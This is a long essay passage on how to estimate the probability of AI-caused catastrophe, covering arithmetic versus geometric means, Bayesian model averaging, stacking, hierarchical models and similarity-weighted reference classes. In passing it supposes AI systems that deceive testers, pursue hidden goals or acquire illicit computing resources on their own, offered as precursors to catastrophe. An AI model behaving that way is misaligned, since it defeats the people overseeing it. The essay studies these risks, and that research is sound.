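Another response to tail dominance is to stop relying on the mean. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 contest entry, Bates argues that "means are misleading" when estimates of a risk span several orders of magnitude. The risk here is that an out-of-control AGI permanently disempowers humanity, assuming that someone builds AGI, with no time limit.

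Bates started from a model by Joe Carlsmith in which six steps must all happen for AI to cause a catastrophe, and asked 42 readers of three online forums how likely each step was. For each step, a simulation picked one person's answer at random, then multiplied the six answers together. It repeated this 5,000 times. The method comes from a 2018 paper on the search for alien civilisations that Ord and Sandberg co-wrote.

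Multiplying probabilities makes low results common. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% can't raise that. The risk was below 3% in just over half of the simulations, so Bates concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world. The essay's headline estimate was 1.6%, the geometric mean of the simulated odds. The arithmetic mean was about 9.7%.

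But the simulated results conflict with the headline figure of 1.6%. The risk was above 35% in 7.6% of the simulations, so the overall probability must be at least 0.076 × 35%, or 2.7%, as a commenter pointed out. If the simulations describe our uncertainty correctly, the probability of catastrophe is their arithmetic mean, 9.7%.

Another commenter showed that relying on the geometric mean can make you reject a bet worth taking. Suppose your chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. A win pays $80 and a loss costs $20. Your overall chance of winning is 25%, so the bet is worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives only about 9%, so you would turn the bet down.

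The simulation also assumes that each person's answers are independent. Suppose Aida gives 10% for each of the six steps and Bjorn gives 99%. Aida's overall probability is one in a million and Bjorn's is 94%, so their average is 47%. If a simulation picks the answer for each step at random from one of them, the average falls to 2.6%, because most runs include several of Aida's low answers. Aida and Bjorn probably disagree about every step for the same underlying reason, and picking each answer separately removes that connection. When Bates multiplied each respondent's own answers instead, the arithmetic mean rose to about 17% and the geometric mean to 2.3%.

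Commenters also objected that a model with six required steps leaves out other routes to the same outcome, and that a model with several routes would produce higher numbers. Bates accepted that uncertainty about the model's structure needed to be treated separately.

The essay's point about distributions is still useful for deciding what to do. Bates compares AI to a house that may have been wired by a bad electrician. If it was, the house has a 50% chance of catching fire each year, and if it wasn't, the chance is 1%. The owner should find out who did the wiring, because it should be replaced if the risk is 50% but may not need any work if the risk is 1%. Until then, an insurer has to charge for the average risk. If a fifth of such houses have bad wiring, the average is 10.8%, even though no single house has that risk.

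The original example can be read the same way. With 90% of the weight on a class with a rate of 0.01%, the risk is probably tiny, but the other 10% is on a class with a rate of 50%, so the overall chance of extinction is still 5.01%. Learning which class was the right guide would move the estimate to either 50% or 0.01%.

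## Bayesian model averaging over reference classes

Forecasters are unlikely to learn for certain which reference class is the right guide to AI, but evidence can make one class more credible than another. Bayesian model averaging is the standard way to adjust a linear average in response to such evidence. The forecaster keeps every class and changes the weights.

### The calculation

1. Give each class a prior weight, the probability that it is the right guide before looking at the evidence.
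2. Estimate how probable the evidence would be if that class were the right guide.
3. Multiply each weight by that probability, then scale the results so that they add up to 100%.
4. Average the classes' rates of catastrophe using the new weights.

Suppose a forecaster gives 20% weight to a class with a 30% rate of catastrophe and 80% to a class with a 0.1% rate. The weighted average is 6.1%. The forecaster then sees evidence that is three times as likely if the first class is the right guide as if the second is.

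| Rate in the class | Prior weight | Probability of the evidence | Weight × probability | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 60% | 12% | 43% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 20% | 16% | 57% |

With the new weights, the mixture is 12.9%. Only the ratio between the two probabilities of the evidence matters, so 6% and 2% would have given the same answer.

Evidence can also change the rate within a class. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, give the general formula, which averages each model's prediction after fitting that model to the same data:

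pooled probability = sum over classes of P(class | evidence) × P(catastrophe | class, evidence)

Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, used this method to forecast when AGI would arrive. In one test he gave equal weight to three rules, which put the chance of building AGI in the first year of research at 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Counting from 1956, the probability of reaching 2020 without AGI was about 12% under the first rule, 61% under the second and 94% under the third, so their weights changed to 7%, 36% and 56%. He estimated a 5.4% chance of AGI by 2036 with the new weights, compared with 9.5% with equal weights.

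Davidson warned against giving a rule a low initial weight on the grounds that it made early AGI likely. Updating on the fact that AGI did not arrive early already reduces the rule's weight, so the forecaster would count the same evidence twice.

### What safe years do

Suppose one class gives a 5% chance of catastrophe each year and another gives 0.01%, and they start with equal weights. A year without a catastrophe has a probability of 95% under the first class and 99.99% under the second, so every safe year shifts the weights slightly towards the second class.

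| Safe years so far | Weight on the 5% class | Mixed risk for the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 37% | 1.9% |
| 25 | 22% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 7.2% | 0.37% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.04% |
| 200 | 0.004% | 0.01% |

The risk within each class stays constant, but the mixed risk falls because the forecaster becomes more confident that the world is safe. Even after 50 years, the 5% class accounts for more than 97% of the mixed risk, although it has only 7.2% of the weight.

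The chance of catastrophe within 50 years is the average of the two classes' 50-year risks, 92.3% and 0.5%, or about 46%. Holding the initial 2.5% annual risk constant would wrongly give 72%.

The calculation counts survival as evidence of a low risk, as Thomas argued it should.

### Weitzman's discount rates

Economists had already encountered this arithmetic with discount rates, which determine how fast the present value of a future benefit shrinks with delay. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Martin Weitzman (1998) asked what to do when nobody knows the right rate.

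Suppose the discount rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. A dollar received in 100 years is worth about 37 cents today at 1% and about a tenth of a cent at 7%. Those values average 18 cents, but discounting at the average rate of 4% gives less than 2 cents. Weitzman advises averaging the values (the discount factors) instead of the rates. At distant dates the 7% scenario contributes almost nothing to the average, so the effective rate falls towards 1%, the lower of the two rates.

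*Hyperbolic discounting* (2018) explains how discounting relates to survival. If you have a 60% chance of living to collect a reward, you should value it at 60% of what it would be worth now. At a constant hazard rate r, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−rt), which is also Weitzman's discount factor. His formula weights each rate by its prior probability times e^(−rt), and Bayesian model averaging gives the same weights after t safe years. Unlike Weitzman's investor, who decides today and learns nothing afterwards, the forecaster updates as the years pass.

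Gollier (2009) objects that Weitzman's argument relies on an arbitrary rule, to invest in any project with a positive expected net present value. He still finds the conclusion qualitatively right under certain conditions. His objection doesn't affect the safe-years calculation, which needs no investment rule.

How far the risk falls depends on the lowest rate the forecaster gives weight to. *Hyperbolic discounting* describes a 1998 proposal by Sozou to spread belief over all possible hazard rates with an exponential distribution. If its mean is k, the mixed hazard after t safe years is k/(1 + kt). With k at 2.5%, the hazard after 50 years is 1.1%, three times the figure in the table. It keeps falling towards zero because the distribution includes rates arbitrarily close to zero.

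### Why years before superhuman AI count for little

People have done AI research since the 1950s without causing a catastrophe, but it would probably be a mistake to enter 70 safe years in the formula and conclude that the 5% class is nearly ruled out.

But the classes give risks for the period after superhuman AI arrives. If both imply almost no risk before then, a year without a catastrophe is almost certain under each, and observing one barely changes the weights. Suppose the dangerous class gives today's AI a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe and the safe class gives it 0.001%. Ten safe years would lower the dangerous class's weight only from 50% to about 49.8%.

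Weitzman considers a similar case, in which the interest rate is known until some date T and unknown afterwards. The effective rate stays constant until T and then begins to fall. For AI, T is the arrival of the first superhuman system.

Davidson's forecast also depends on when the count starts. If he had started in 2000 instead of 1956, the 1-in-10 rule would have kept about 15% of the weight in 2020 instead of 7%. Humans have not yet lived alongside superhuman AI, so there are no years of surviving it to count.

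Even after the risk begins, we might learn little from surviving the first few years. The table assumes a constant yearly risk, but the risk could grow as systems become more capable. If it starts at 0.1% and doubles every year, the chance of getting through the first five years is 97%, compared with 77% at a constant 5%. By the seventh year, the yearly risk would be 6.4%.

A commenter on *grokking semi informative priors over ai timelines* criticized Davidson's model for a related reason, arguing that the search for AGI isn't a series of trials in which the first has any sensible probability. Another replied that Davidson relaxes this assumption and finds that doing so has little effect. In one of his extensions, AGI requires several independent achievements, so the yearly chance starts very low, rises and then slowly declines. The reply is reasonable for a forecast made after 64 years of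 trials, but it would be much less convincing for one made after only five years of living with superhuman AI.

### When no class is the right model

A reference class is only a partial model of the evidence. The record of asteroid impacts supplies a rate of extinction but nothing about how often an AI system would find security flaws or deceive its testers. The forecaster has to decide what "AI is like other extinction threats" implies about those frequencies. The factor of three in the first example would therefore usually be a judgment, like the prior weights.

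Even when the evidence is a simple count, its probability depends on assumptions made within the class. Laplace's rule, which starts from a 50% risk, gives ten harmless inventions in a row a probability of 9%. The Beta(0.01, 0.99) distribution, which starts from a 1% risk, gives the same record 97%. Replacing Laplace's rule with this distribution multiplies the technology class's weight relative to the other classes by nearly 11. Yao and colleagues warn that weights change like this even when the new prior hardly affects a model's own estimates. Making a vague prior ten times wider can cut the model's weight roughly tenfold while leaving its estimate almost unchanged.

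Bayesian model averaging also assumes that one model on the list is true, which statisticians call the M-closed case. *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024) notes that the usual software makes this assumption by default. In the M-open case, the true process is not on the list and nobody can specify it. Advanced AI is probably an M-open case, because it may not behave like either a new species or an ordinary invention.

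When none of the models is right, more data can make the answer worse. Suppose an event happens 30% of the time, but the only two models on the list give it 10% and 50%. Weighting them equally gives the correct 30%. After 100 cases with 30 events, however, the data favour the 50% model by about 1,260 to 1, which moves the mixture to almost exactly 50%.

*Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* (2023) reports that the weights often collapse onto one model like this even when several predict about equally well, and that a fresh sample from the same process can favour a different one. A high weight means only that a class did better than its rivals. If two classes gave the evidence probabilities of 0.3% and 0.1%, the first would gain as much weight as it did in the original example, but they would both seem to be poor guides. *The Past and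 Future of AI Scientists* (2026) therefore recommends checking whether each model fits the data at all, separately from comparing it with the others.

One response is to reserve some weight for a class nobody has thought of, but that class needs a rate too. Giving it 10% of the weight in the original example would put the mixture between 5.5%, if its rate was zero, and 15.5%, if its rate was 100%.

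### Stacking

Yao and colleagues recommend stacking for M-open problems. Stacking looks for the combination of models that predicts best, rather than for the true model. The analyst leaves out each past case in turn, fits every model to the remaining cases, and records the probability each model gives to the omitted outcome. The analyst then chooses the weights that maximise the average logarithm of the combined probability. In the example with 30 events in 100 cases, stacking gives the two models equal weights and so recovers the observed rate of 30%.

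Stacking needs a record that includes both catastrophes and safe years. If the record contains only safe years, even just one, stacking puts 100% of the weight on the class with the lowest rate, because that fits the record best. After one safe year, Bayesian model averaging would lower the weight on the 5% class only from 50% to 48.7%, which is far more sensible.

### Hierarchical models

Yao and colleagues would ideally replace separate models with one larger model that contains them all as special cases. A hierarchical model does this for groups of data. It gives each reference class its own rate, assumes that the rates come from a common distribution, and estimates from the data how widely they vary. Each class's estimate then shrinks towards the overall average. *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018) says that the amount of shrinkage depends on how much data the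 class has and how much the classes differ.

Consider the dispute over whether light rail needs its own class. Suppose ten light-rail projects overran by 50% on average and rail projects in general by 40%. Individual projects vary with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and types of rail with one of 10 points. With normal distributions, the share of the gap to keep is:

10² ÷ (10² + 30²/10) = 53%

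The estimate for light rail is therefore about 45%. With 90 light-rail projects, it would be 49%. If types of rail varied by only 3 points, ten projects would move the estimate to just 41%. The data determine how much the narrow class's estimate draws on the broad class, so the planner doesn't have to choose between the two.

For a class with no finished cases, the same formula returns the overall average. A forecast for AI would therefore depend entirely on the spread of rates across the other classes, of which there are only about half a dozen, chosen by hand. It would also assume that AI's rate comes from the same distribution as the rates for asteroids and invasive mammals. *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021) notes that a hierarchical model can make predictions for a new group, but that the paper's own method can guarantee their coverage only under stronger assumptions about how similar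 the groups are.

### Reconciling models that disagree

Roth and Tolbert's method for correcting disagreeing models against outcomes doesn't require either model to be true. If one model's forecasts are more than five percentage points above the other's for every patient in a group, at least one model's average forecast must be more than 2.5 points from the group's actual rate.

Every correction reduces the model's squared error, which can't fall below zero, so the process has to end. In Roth and Tolbert's example, the models start with a squared error of at most 0.1 and end up within five points of each other in 95% of cases. Leaving aside constant factors, this takes up to 800 rounds and about 34,000 cases. For AI catastrophe, there are no outcomes to correct the models with.

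### Can any evidence move the weights?

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a LessWrong post from February 2026, argues that no amount of ordinary data would settle the weights for AI. It calls a probability canonical if reasonable scientific frameworks all give roughly the same figure from the available evidence. The chance of a large asteroid impact is canonical because astronomers can track orbits and everyone agrees on what the orbits imply.

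For AI, the author contrasts two frameworks. One is loosely based on Nick Bostrom's comparison of AGI to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and the other on Eliezer Yudkowsky's parable mocking that comparison, in which AGI is an incoming asteroid. Both frameworks fit the history of AI so far. If they give that history the same probability, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the evidence leaves the prior weights unchanged. The author calls this evidential screening.

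The author argues that averaging over many models doesn't help, because the weight each model deserves also depends on the framework. The post treats each framework as a programming language, in which a theory loses half its prior weight for every extra bit needed to write it down. Theories of doom may be short in one language and long in the other. The number of bits needed to translate between the languages limits how far the odds can differ, but a total of 10 bits still allows a factor of 1,024. One forecaster could then give the 30% class odds of 32 to 1 and another 1 to 32. If the other class has a rate of 0.1%, their mixtures would be 29% and 1%.

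The post also claims that the same event can push the frameworks in opposite directions. Suppose a new AI model finds many unknown security flaws. Someone worried about alignment may see capabilities advancing faster than our ability to control them, while someone else sees a warning that will prompt regulation. If this keeps happening, the gap between their views changes at random instead of closing.

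A critic in the comments replied that new events can still be predictable. Aliens whose planet had never been hit by a meteor could still see a moon-sized one coming and work out what it would do. The critic said that people argue about AI from models of algorithms, economics and politics, and that everyday facts bear on all of these, so an ideal reasoner could use those facts to overwhelm any prior. The author answered that everyone accepts the physics of meteors, but people dispute the mechanism for AI, and even plentiful data can't settle the dispute if both sides predict them equally well.

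The claim holds, almost by definition, for frameworks that agree on the probability of every observation before a catastrophe. It doesn't follow that the frameworks people actually hold are like this. Someone who expects trained systems to pursue hidden goals should give a different probability to finding such goals in tests than someone who doesn't.

The post goes further and claims that even a thousand years of safe AI would leave the priors unchanged. If the yearly risk is 5% under one framework and 0.01% under another, a thousand safe years would favour the second by more than 10²² to 1. The claim holds only if the dangerous framework also implies almost no risk over those thousand years, and such a framework would hardly imply that AI is dangerous any time soon.

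The argument about opposite updates confuses how an event changes the risk within a framework with how probable the framework made the event. In the original example, suppose the discovery of security flaws raises the first class's rate from 30% to 35% and halves the second's to 0.05%. If the discovery was also three times as likely under the first class, the mixture still rises, to 15%. Someone who gives weight to both frameworks can therefore learn from the event, even though people committed to one or the other would update in opposite directions.

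Even if the critic's ideal reasoner can extract this information, real people may not be able to. They may not know what their framework predicts until after the event, and can then decide that it predicted whatever happened. To address this, the author proposes that rival camps agree in advance on a precursor of catastrophe and on which way seeing it would shift their views. The post's example is an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing resources on its own.

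Suppose such an event has a 20% chance each year under the 30% class and a 1% chance under the 0.1% class. If it happened in the first year, the weight on the 30% class would rise from 20% to 83%, and the mixture from 6.1% to 25%. Five years without it would instead lower the mixture to 2.5%. This test can begin before anyone builds superhuman AI, unlike a count of years without extinction.

The post's second argument is about definitions. If the catastrophe is a *permanent* loss of humanity's potential, no finite stretch of history can confirm it, because recovery might always come later. Any rule that classifies futures after a finite time will therefore get some of them wrong, and two frameworks may choose different rules. This is a problem for estimates of disempowerment, but a forecaster who asks whether humans will be extinct by 2100 largely avoids it.

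## Weighting classes by the causal features they share with advanced AI

Bayesian model averaging adjusts the weights on reference classes as evidence arrives, but the forecaster still has to choose the starting weights. The forecaster can give more weight to the classes that most resemble advanced AI, but then has to decide which resemblances matter.

### Averaging past cases by similarity

Billot, Gilboa and colleagues (2005), in *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies*, imagine a physician who wants to predict how a treatment will turn out for a new patient. She could look only at past patients with the same age, heart condition and other measurements, but there may be very few of them. She could use every past patient, but many will be quite unlike the new one. The formula in the paper lets each past case count in proportion to its similarity to the new case:

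probability of an outcome = total similarity of past cases with that outcome ÷ total similarity of all past cases

Suppose four past patients match the new one closely (similarity 1), and one of them had complications. Another 20 match loosely (similarity 0.25), and ten of those had complications. The estimate is (1 + 10 × 0.25) ÷ (4 + 20 × 0.25), or 39%, which is between the 25% rate among the close matches and the 50% rate among the loose ones.

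If the physician gives all 24 patients the same similarity, she gets the ordinary base rate of 46%. If she gives a similarity of zero to everyone except exact matches, she gets the rate in the narrowest class, which is the class Reichenbach recommended using. The formula also allows weightings between these two extremes.

Billot and colleagues derive the similarity-weighted average from two axioms. The invariance axiom requires that the order of the cases in the records not affect the probability. (If recent cases matter more, the date can be one of the features.) The concatenation axiom requires that merging two sets of records give a probability between those that each set gave alone. Anyone whose beliefs satisfy both axioms, plus a technical condition, must be taking a similarity-weighted average.

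The technical condition requires at least three possible outcomes, which a forecaster can get by dividing human survival into survival with and without disempowerment. *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies* (Wang 2019), a comment with the same main title, strengthens the theorem to cover situations where several past cases support the same probabilities, as a hundred harmless inventions might.

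To get from this general average to the physician's formula, Billot and colleagues also assume that an outcome missing from the records has a probability of zero. They find this acceptable for large databases, but it would make extinction by an invention impossible. Without that assumption, each case can support any probability, and a forecaster can apply the same average to whole classes:

prior = (s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + … + sₙpₙ) ÷ (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

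Here s is a class's similarity to advanced AI and p is its rate of catastrophe. This is linear pooling with weights proportional to similarity, so one class with a high rate can still dominate the result.

The concatenation axiom isn't always reasonable. Billot and colleagues mention someone who learns a coin's bias and then predicts several tosses. Suppose one record of the coin shows only heads and another shows only tails. Either record alone makes it almost certain that the next two tosses will match, but together they suggest a fair coin, which gives a 50% chance that the tosses will differ. Advanced AI could create a similar problem if it combined the goals of a species with the rapid spread of a technology, and the combination was more dangerous than either alone.

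The axioms also don't specify which features make two cases similar. Billot and colleagues call this an empirical question and would estimate the similarities from past data, much as Theising chose characteristics for forecasting company sales. Advanced AI has no past outcomes to use, so a forecaster needs some other reason to count one feature and ignore another.

### Causal features and superficial ones

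Clement and Gentner point out in *Systematicity as a Selection Constraint in Analogical Mapping* that two domains always share more partial similarities than good analogies, so people who draw analogies have to select which similarities to use.

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have life because they resemble the Earth. They orbit the Sun and rotate on their axes, and some have moons. Mary Hesse's *Models and Analogies in Science* distinguishes the resemblances between two cases from the causal relations within each case. Reid listed resemblances but did not show that rotation or moons had helped to produce life on Earth. Liquid water did help, so a planet without it is a poor analogy even if it shares the features Reid listed.

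Paul Bartha developed the idea in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010). On his account, a good analogy starts with an explicit explanation of how the features of the known case connect to its outcome. The new case must have no known difference that would break this connection. For a prediction, the explanation should cover the causes that promoted the outcome and any that worked against it.

A feature of a reference class deserves weight if it helped produce or prevent catastrophe in the past cases. Freitas-Groff included other primates because they have large frontal lobes and use tools, but those features don't seem to be enough to endanger other species. His island figures differ for predators and herbivores, which suggests that what a newcomer does to its neighbours matters more than the fact that it is new.

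A newcomer may not need intelligence to harm existing species. Freitas-Groff mentions that cyanobacteria may have triggered Snowball Earth, an extreme ice age, and that burrowing worms may have caused a mass extinction of some of the earliest animals. If so, they did this harm by changing the environment other species depended on. That widens the set of relevant newcomers and suggests that someone could worry about AI's use of resources without assuming AI would resemble a human mind.

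For technologies, the important causes may be the ones that prevented disaster. When early steam boilers exploded, engineers could study the wreckage and design safer ones. If this kind of correction kept past inventions survivable, their good record is relevant to advanced AI only as far as people will be able to correct AI too.

Causes are hard to isolate in the human record because humans brought planning, weapons, fire and growing numbers to new continents together, often while the climate was changing. A single episode can't show how much each contributed.

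### A worked example

The scores below are illustrative. A score of 1 means the class closely resembles advanced AI on that feature, 0.5 means a partial resemblance, and 0 means little or none. For the species class, "capability advantage" means humans' advantage over other animals.

| Feature | Humans as a new species | Technologies | States and corporations | Product defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
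| Goal-directed behaviour | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Capability advantage over humans | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Deliberate design | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Speed of spread | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance to correct errors | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row assumes that developers will be able to correct a superhuman AI's mistakes. Other animals had no way to correct humans, so the species class scores 0.

The next step is to decide how much each feature matters. Someone who thinks of advanced AI mainly as an agent might focus on the features that made humans dangerous to other animals, while someone who thinks of it mainly as a tool might focus on those that have kept technology under control.

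| Feature | Agent weights | Tool weights |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed behaviour | 40% | 10% |
| Capability advantage over humans | 40% | 10% |
| Deliberate design | 5% | 30% |
| Speed of spread | 5% | 10% |
| Chance to correct errors | 10% | 40% |

A class's similarity is the weighted sum of its scores. With the agent weights, for example, technologies get 0.05 for design, 0.025 for spread and 0.1 for correction, which add up to 0.175. Dividing each class's similarity by the sum of all four gives its weight.

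| Class | Assumed extinction rate | Class weight, agent | Class weight, tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans as a new species | 50% | 42% | 8% |
| Technologies | 0.5% | 9% | 31% |
| States and corporations | 0.05% | 39% | 31% |
| Product defects | 0.005% | 9% | 31% |
| **Prior for human extinction** | | **21%** | **4.3%** |

The 50% is the megafauna rate for humans alone. The other rates come from applying Jeffreys's rule to assumed records of about 100 inventions, 1,000 states and corporations, and 10,000 products, none of which ended humanity. The priors don't specify a date by which a catastrophe would occur.

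The species rate has to be the human rate, because the scores describe humans. An average primate has a much lower rate, but it would also score close to zero for capability advantage, so combining its rate with the human scores would not describe any real newcomer.

The two priors differ by a factor of five, and the species class supplies at least 96% of each. The feature weights therefore affect the priors almost entirely by changing how much weight that class gets. Raising the agent view's weight on deliberate design from 5% to 10%, and lowering its weight on speed of spread by the same five percentage points, would hardly change the result.

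The score for correcting errors matters far more. If developers will not be able to correct a superhuman AI, the species class scores 1 on the last row and the other three classes score 0. The agent prior then rises from 21% to 27%, and the tool prior rises from 4.3% to 18%. Evidence about whether people will be able to correct AI therefore matters most to someone who trusts the record of technology because people could fix its faults.

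The result also depends on how quickly a class loses weight as it becomes less similar to advanced AI. Billot and colleagues mention a formula in which similarity falls exponentially with distance. If a class loses half its weight for every 0.1 by which its weighted score falls short of 1, the original scores give an agent prior of 29% and a tool prior of 0.55%. The two priors now differ by a factor of more than 50, although the scores, feature weights and extinction rates haven't changed.

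Neither formula is obviously right. A simple sum treats features as substitutes, so a class with goals but no capability advantage still gets some weight. If only the combination is dangerous, a class that lacks either feature may be a poor guide, and the steeper formula reflects this more closely. A forecaster who reports a similarity-weighted prior should therefore give the formula as well as the scores.

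### Evidence counted twice

Technologies and product defects have identical scores in the example, and they overlap, since cars and drugs are technologies. With the tool weights, they together receive 61% of the total, largely because they are counted as two classes. If they shared the weight of a single class, as Cotton-Barratt suggested for near-copies of a model, the tool prior would rise from 4.3% to 6.0%.

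The formula can't detect duplicates by itself. Billot and colleagues assume that every repetition of a case adds information, which is true when another patient has the same measurements and outcome, but not when someone enters one patient twice. Copying part of the database moves the answer towards the copied part, although copying all of it makes no difference because every total doubles.

In the species class, for example, nine of the 17 rows in Freitas-Groff's table of eventual extinction rates come from the loss of large mammals after humans arrived. Three use the raw losses, measured by megafauna species, by megafauna genera, and by large and medium-sized mammals. The other six divide those losses by the number of great apes or primates. Five more rows use projections of current mammal extinctions, and three concern invasive mammals.

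The plain average of the 17 rows is 11.9%. Averaging within each of the three bodies of evidence, then across them, gives 8.2%. Freitas-Groff's reductions for redundancy depend on his judgment of how much the estimates overlap.

If the estimates are equally reliable and each pair has the same correlation ρ, a standard formula gives the number of independent estimates that would be equally informative:

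effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Nine estimates are worth about 1.1 independent ones if their correlation is 0.9, and 1.8 if it is 0.5. Nobody has measured the correlation for the species rows, but it must be high, since a mistake about what killed the megafauna would affect all nine.

Classes can resemble each other without being duplicates. States and animal species both pursue goals, but the evidence about them comes from separate records. One way to check for duplication is to ask whether a single discovery would change both rates. For example, finding that climate had killed most of the megafauna would lower the rates in all nine rows but leave the figures for states unchanged.

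### Close matches and large samples

A class of close matches is usually small. In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), Kahneman asks whether the right class for a director's new film is the director's earlier films or similar films. The director's earlier films share more with the new one, but there may be only a few.

When a forecaster uses the average of a class as the forecast for a new case, two sources of error matter:

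expected squared error in the average = bias² + variance ÷ n

Bias is the gap between the class's true average and the right expectation for the new case. Suppose sales vary from film to film with a standard deviation of $60 million. The director's own films have no bias, but there are only three, so their average has a typical error of about $35 million. The average of 200 similar films, with a bias of $20 million, has a typical error of about $20 million. The larger class gives the better estimate until the director has made nine films.

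Similarity weights are a compromise, but they reduce the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the similarities divided by the sum of their squares. The physician's 24 patients, with similarities of 1 and 0.25, are equivalent to about 15 equally weighted patients. If she cut the similarity of the loose matches to 0.05, they would be equivalent to about six. Her estimate would then rely more on the close matches but be more vulnerable to chance.

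For advanced AI, neither side of the trade-off can be measured. Humans are a single case, so there is no way to estimate from them how much the effects of such newcomers vary, and the bias of the larger primate class as a guide to AI is unknown. Billot and colleagues intended their formula for databases that have many cases, but too few that match the new case on every feature. They warn that with only one case, the formula assigns a probability of 100% to whatever happened in that case.

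### Tests of structured analogy

In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) tested whether rating the similarity of past cases improves forecasts. They asked experts to predict the decisions people made in eight conflicts. In their method, each expert lists past cases, rates how similar each one is to the new conflict, and matches each case's outcome to a possible outcome of the new conflict. An administrator, rather than the expert, then works out the forecast.

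Experts who used only their own judgment were right 32% of the time. Chance guesses in the pair's companion study were right 28% of the time, according to Innovations Report's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*. Forecasts made with structured analogies were right 46% of the time, rising to 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.

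That 60% doesn't show that direct experience improves the method by 14 points. Experts with relevant experience may forecast better anyway, and the conflicts that bring several analogies to mind may be easier to predict. The study also covers only eight conflicts, however many experts took part.

*Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) reports two tests. In the first, on private-equity investments, a reference class of analogies did better than a few analogies the decision maker already knew. In the second, on film revenue, combining reference classes with similarity judgments produced better forecasts than regression models did. Film revenue and construction budgets both offer many completed cases, unlike human extinction.

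Many forecasters seem to rely on a few familiar analogies. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* reports that the head of a major film studio usually forecast revenue from one comparable film and had never used more than two. It also describes a private-equity group whose median forecast return on an investment was about 50%, more than double the return on the most similar investments. The investment was still under way, so the comparison doesn't show which figure was right.

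Later tests of structured analogy have been less encouraging. Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, asked 55 experts about two government programmes in an EU country, one subsidising laptops for students and one training parents in internet safety. Twenty experts forecast without help, and another 20 first listed and rated analogies. The average error across five questions was 95% of the true value without analogies and 87% with them.

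Nearly all the benefit came from one question, about how many weeks it would take for half the eligible students to join the laptop scheme. Analogies cut the average error on that question from 214% to 146%. On the other four questions, the average error was 65% without analogies and 72% with them. The experts who used analogies made their own final forecasts, so the study didn't test a formula that weights cases by similarity.

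In *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami gave business students a disguised description of a real space mission. Everyone answered the first two questions, both yes-or-no, correctly. For the third, they chose one of five ranges for the share of its goals the mission would achieve. Unaided students were right 22.6% of the time, and students using analogies 27.3%.

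Those percentages correspond to 12 correct answers out of 53 and 12 out of 44, so the improvement seems to come from fewer students answering the second time, not from more of them being right. All the students in the second round had also seen the question two days earlier.

Group discussion looked more promising in both studies. Five experienced experts who pooled their analogies had an average error of 43% on the government programmes, and just over half of the student groups chose the right range for the space mission. But Green and Armstrong found that collaboration did not help, and the later results come from only a few groups.

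Litsiou and colleagues cite a review by Armstrong and Green in which structured analogies reduced errors by an average of 40% across ten comparisons. Those comparisons came from only three studies, and Armstrong and Green had invented the method. Structured analogies probably help when experts know several relevant cases, but none of these tests shows that similarity weights can produce accurate probabilities for rare events.

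Psychologists have found that people tend to recall cases that are similar on the surface, even though they judge an analogy to be sound when its causal structure matches. A forecaster listing reference classes for AI may therefore think first of computers, robots and other things that look like AI. Writing down what could cause a catastrophe before searching for cases might reduce this bias.

### Whether choosing features brings back the inside view

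One objection is that feature weights only make reference-class tennis more elaborate. Forecasters use the outside view partly to avoid relying on their own theories about a case, and choosing features seems to bring those theories back. Someone who gives goal-directed behaviour a weight of 40% probably does so because they already think goals would make AI dangerous, so the table produces the high number they expected.

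The objection is partly right. The scores for AI depend on a view of how AI will work, so the resulting prior isn't neutral between theories.

But forecasters who leave out the features are still making a judgment. Giving every class the same weight assumes that product recalls are as good a guide to AI as the arrival of humans, and choosing a single class assumes even more. An explicit table at least lets people find the source of a disagreement. If two forecasters accept the tool weights but expect 4.3% and 18%, they disagree about whether developers will be able to correct AI, and they can argue about that directly.

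Some of the judgments also have nothing to do with AI. Palaeontologists can study whether hunting killed the megafauna, and engineers can study how often recalls prevent deaths. Their findings can show that a feature mattered in the past, but not that advanced AI will have it.

In a 2010 post, Eliezer Yudkowsky made a different complaint, that people use the outside view as a "conversation-halter" when they name a reference class and then refuse to discuss whether it fits. An earlier dialogue, *The Outside View’s Domain*, mocks the same habit. In it, Plato argues that life must come from death because waking comes from sleeping. When his companion replies that these are different things, Plato accuses him of taking the inside view to avoid an obvious generalisation.

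Freitas-Groff responds to the 2010 post by recommending that forecasters use a reference class as a starting point, then update on arguments about AI, expressed as likelihood ratios. This answers the complaint about refusing to discuss differences, but it doesn't show that a poor class is a good starting point.

Yudkowsky later proposed a test for poor reference classes in an exchange with Karnofsky, who had compared advanced AI to advice-giving software such as Google Maps. Yudkowsky objected that advanced AI differs from Google Maps and the review site Yelp far more than those two differ from each other. He also suspected that people sometimes choose a class's members after the fact because those members had the desired outcome.

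Failing the first part of this test is a good reason to reduce a class's weight, but excluding every class that fails it might leave none. Humans and chimpanzees are more like each other than either is like a computer program, and the same is true of cars and drugs.

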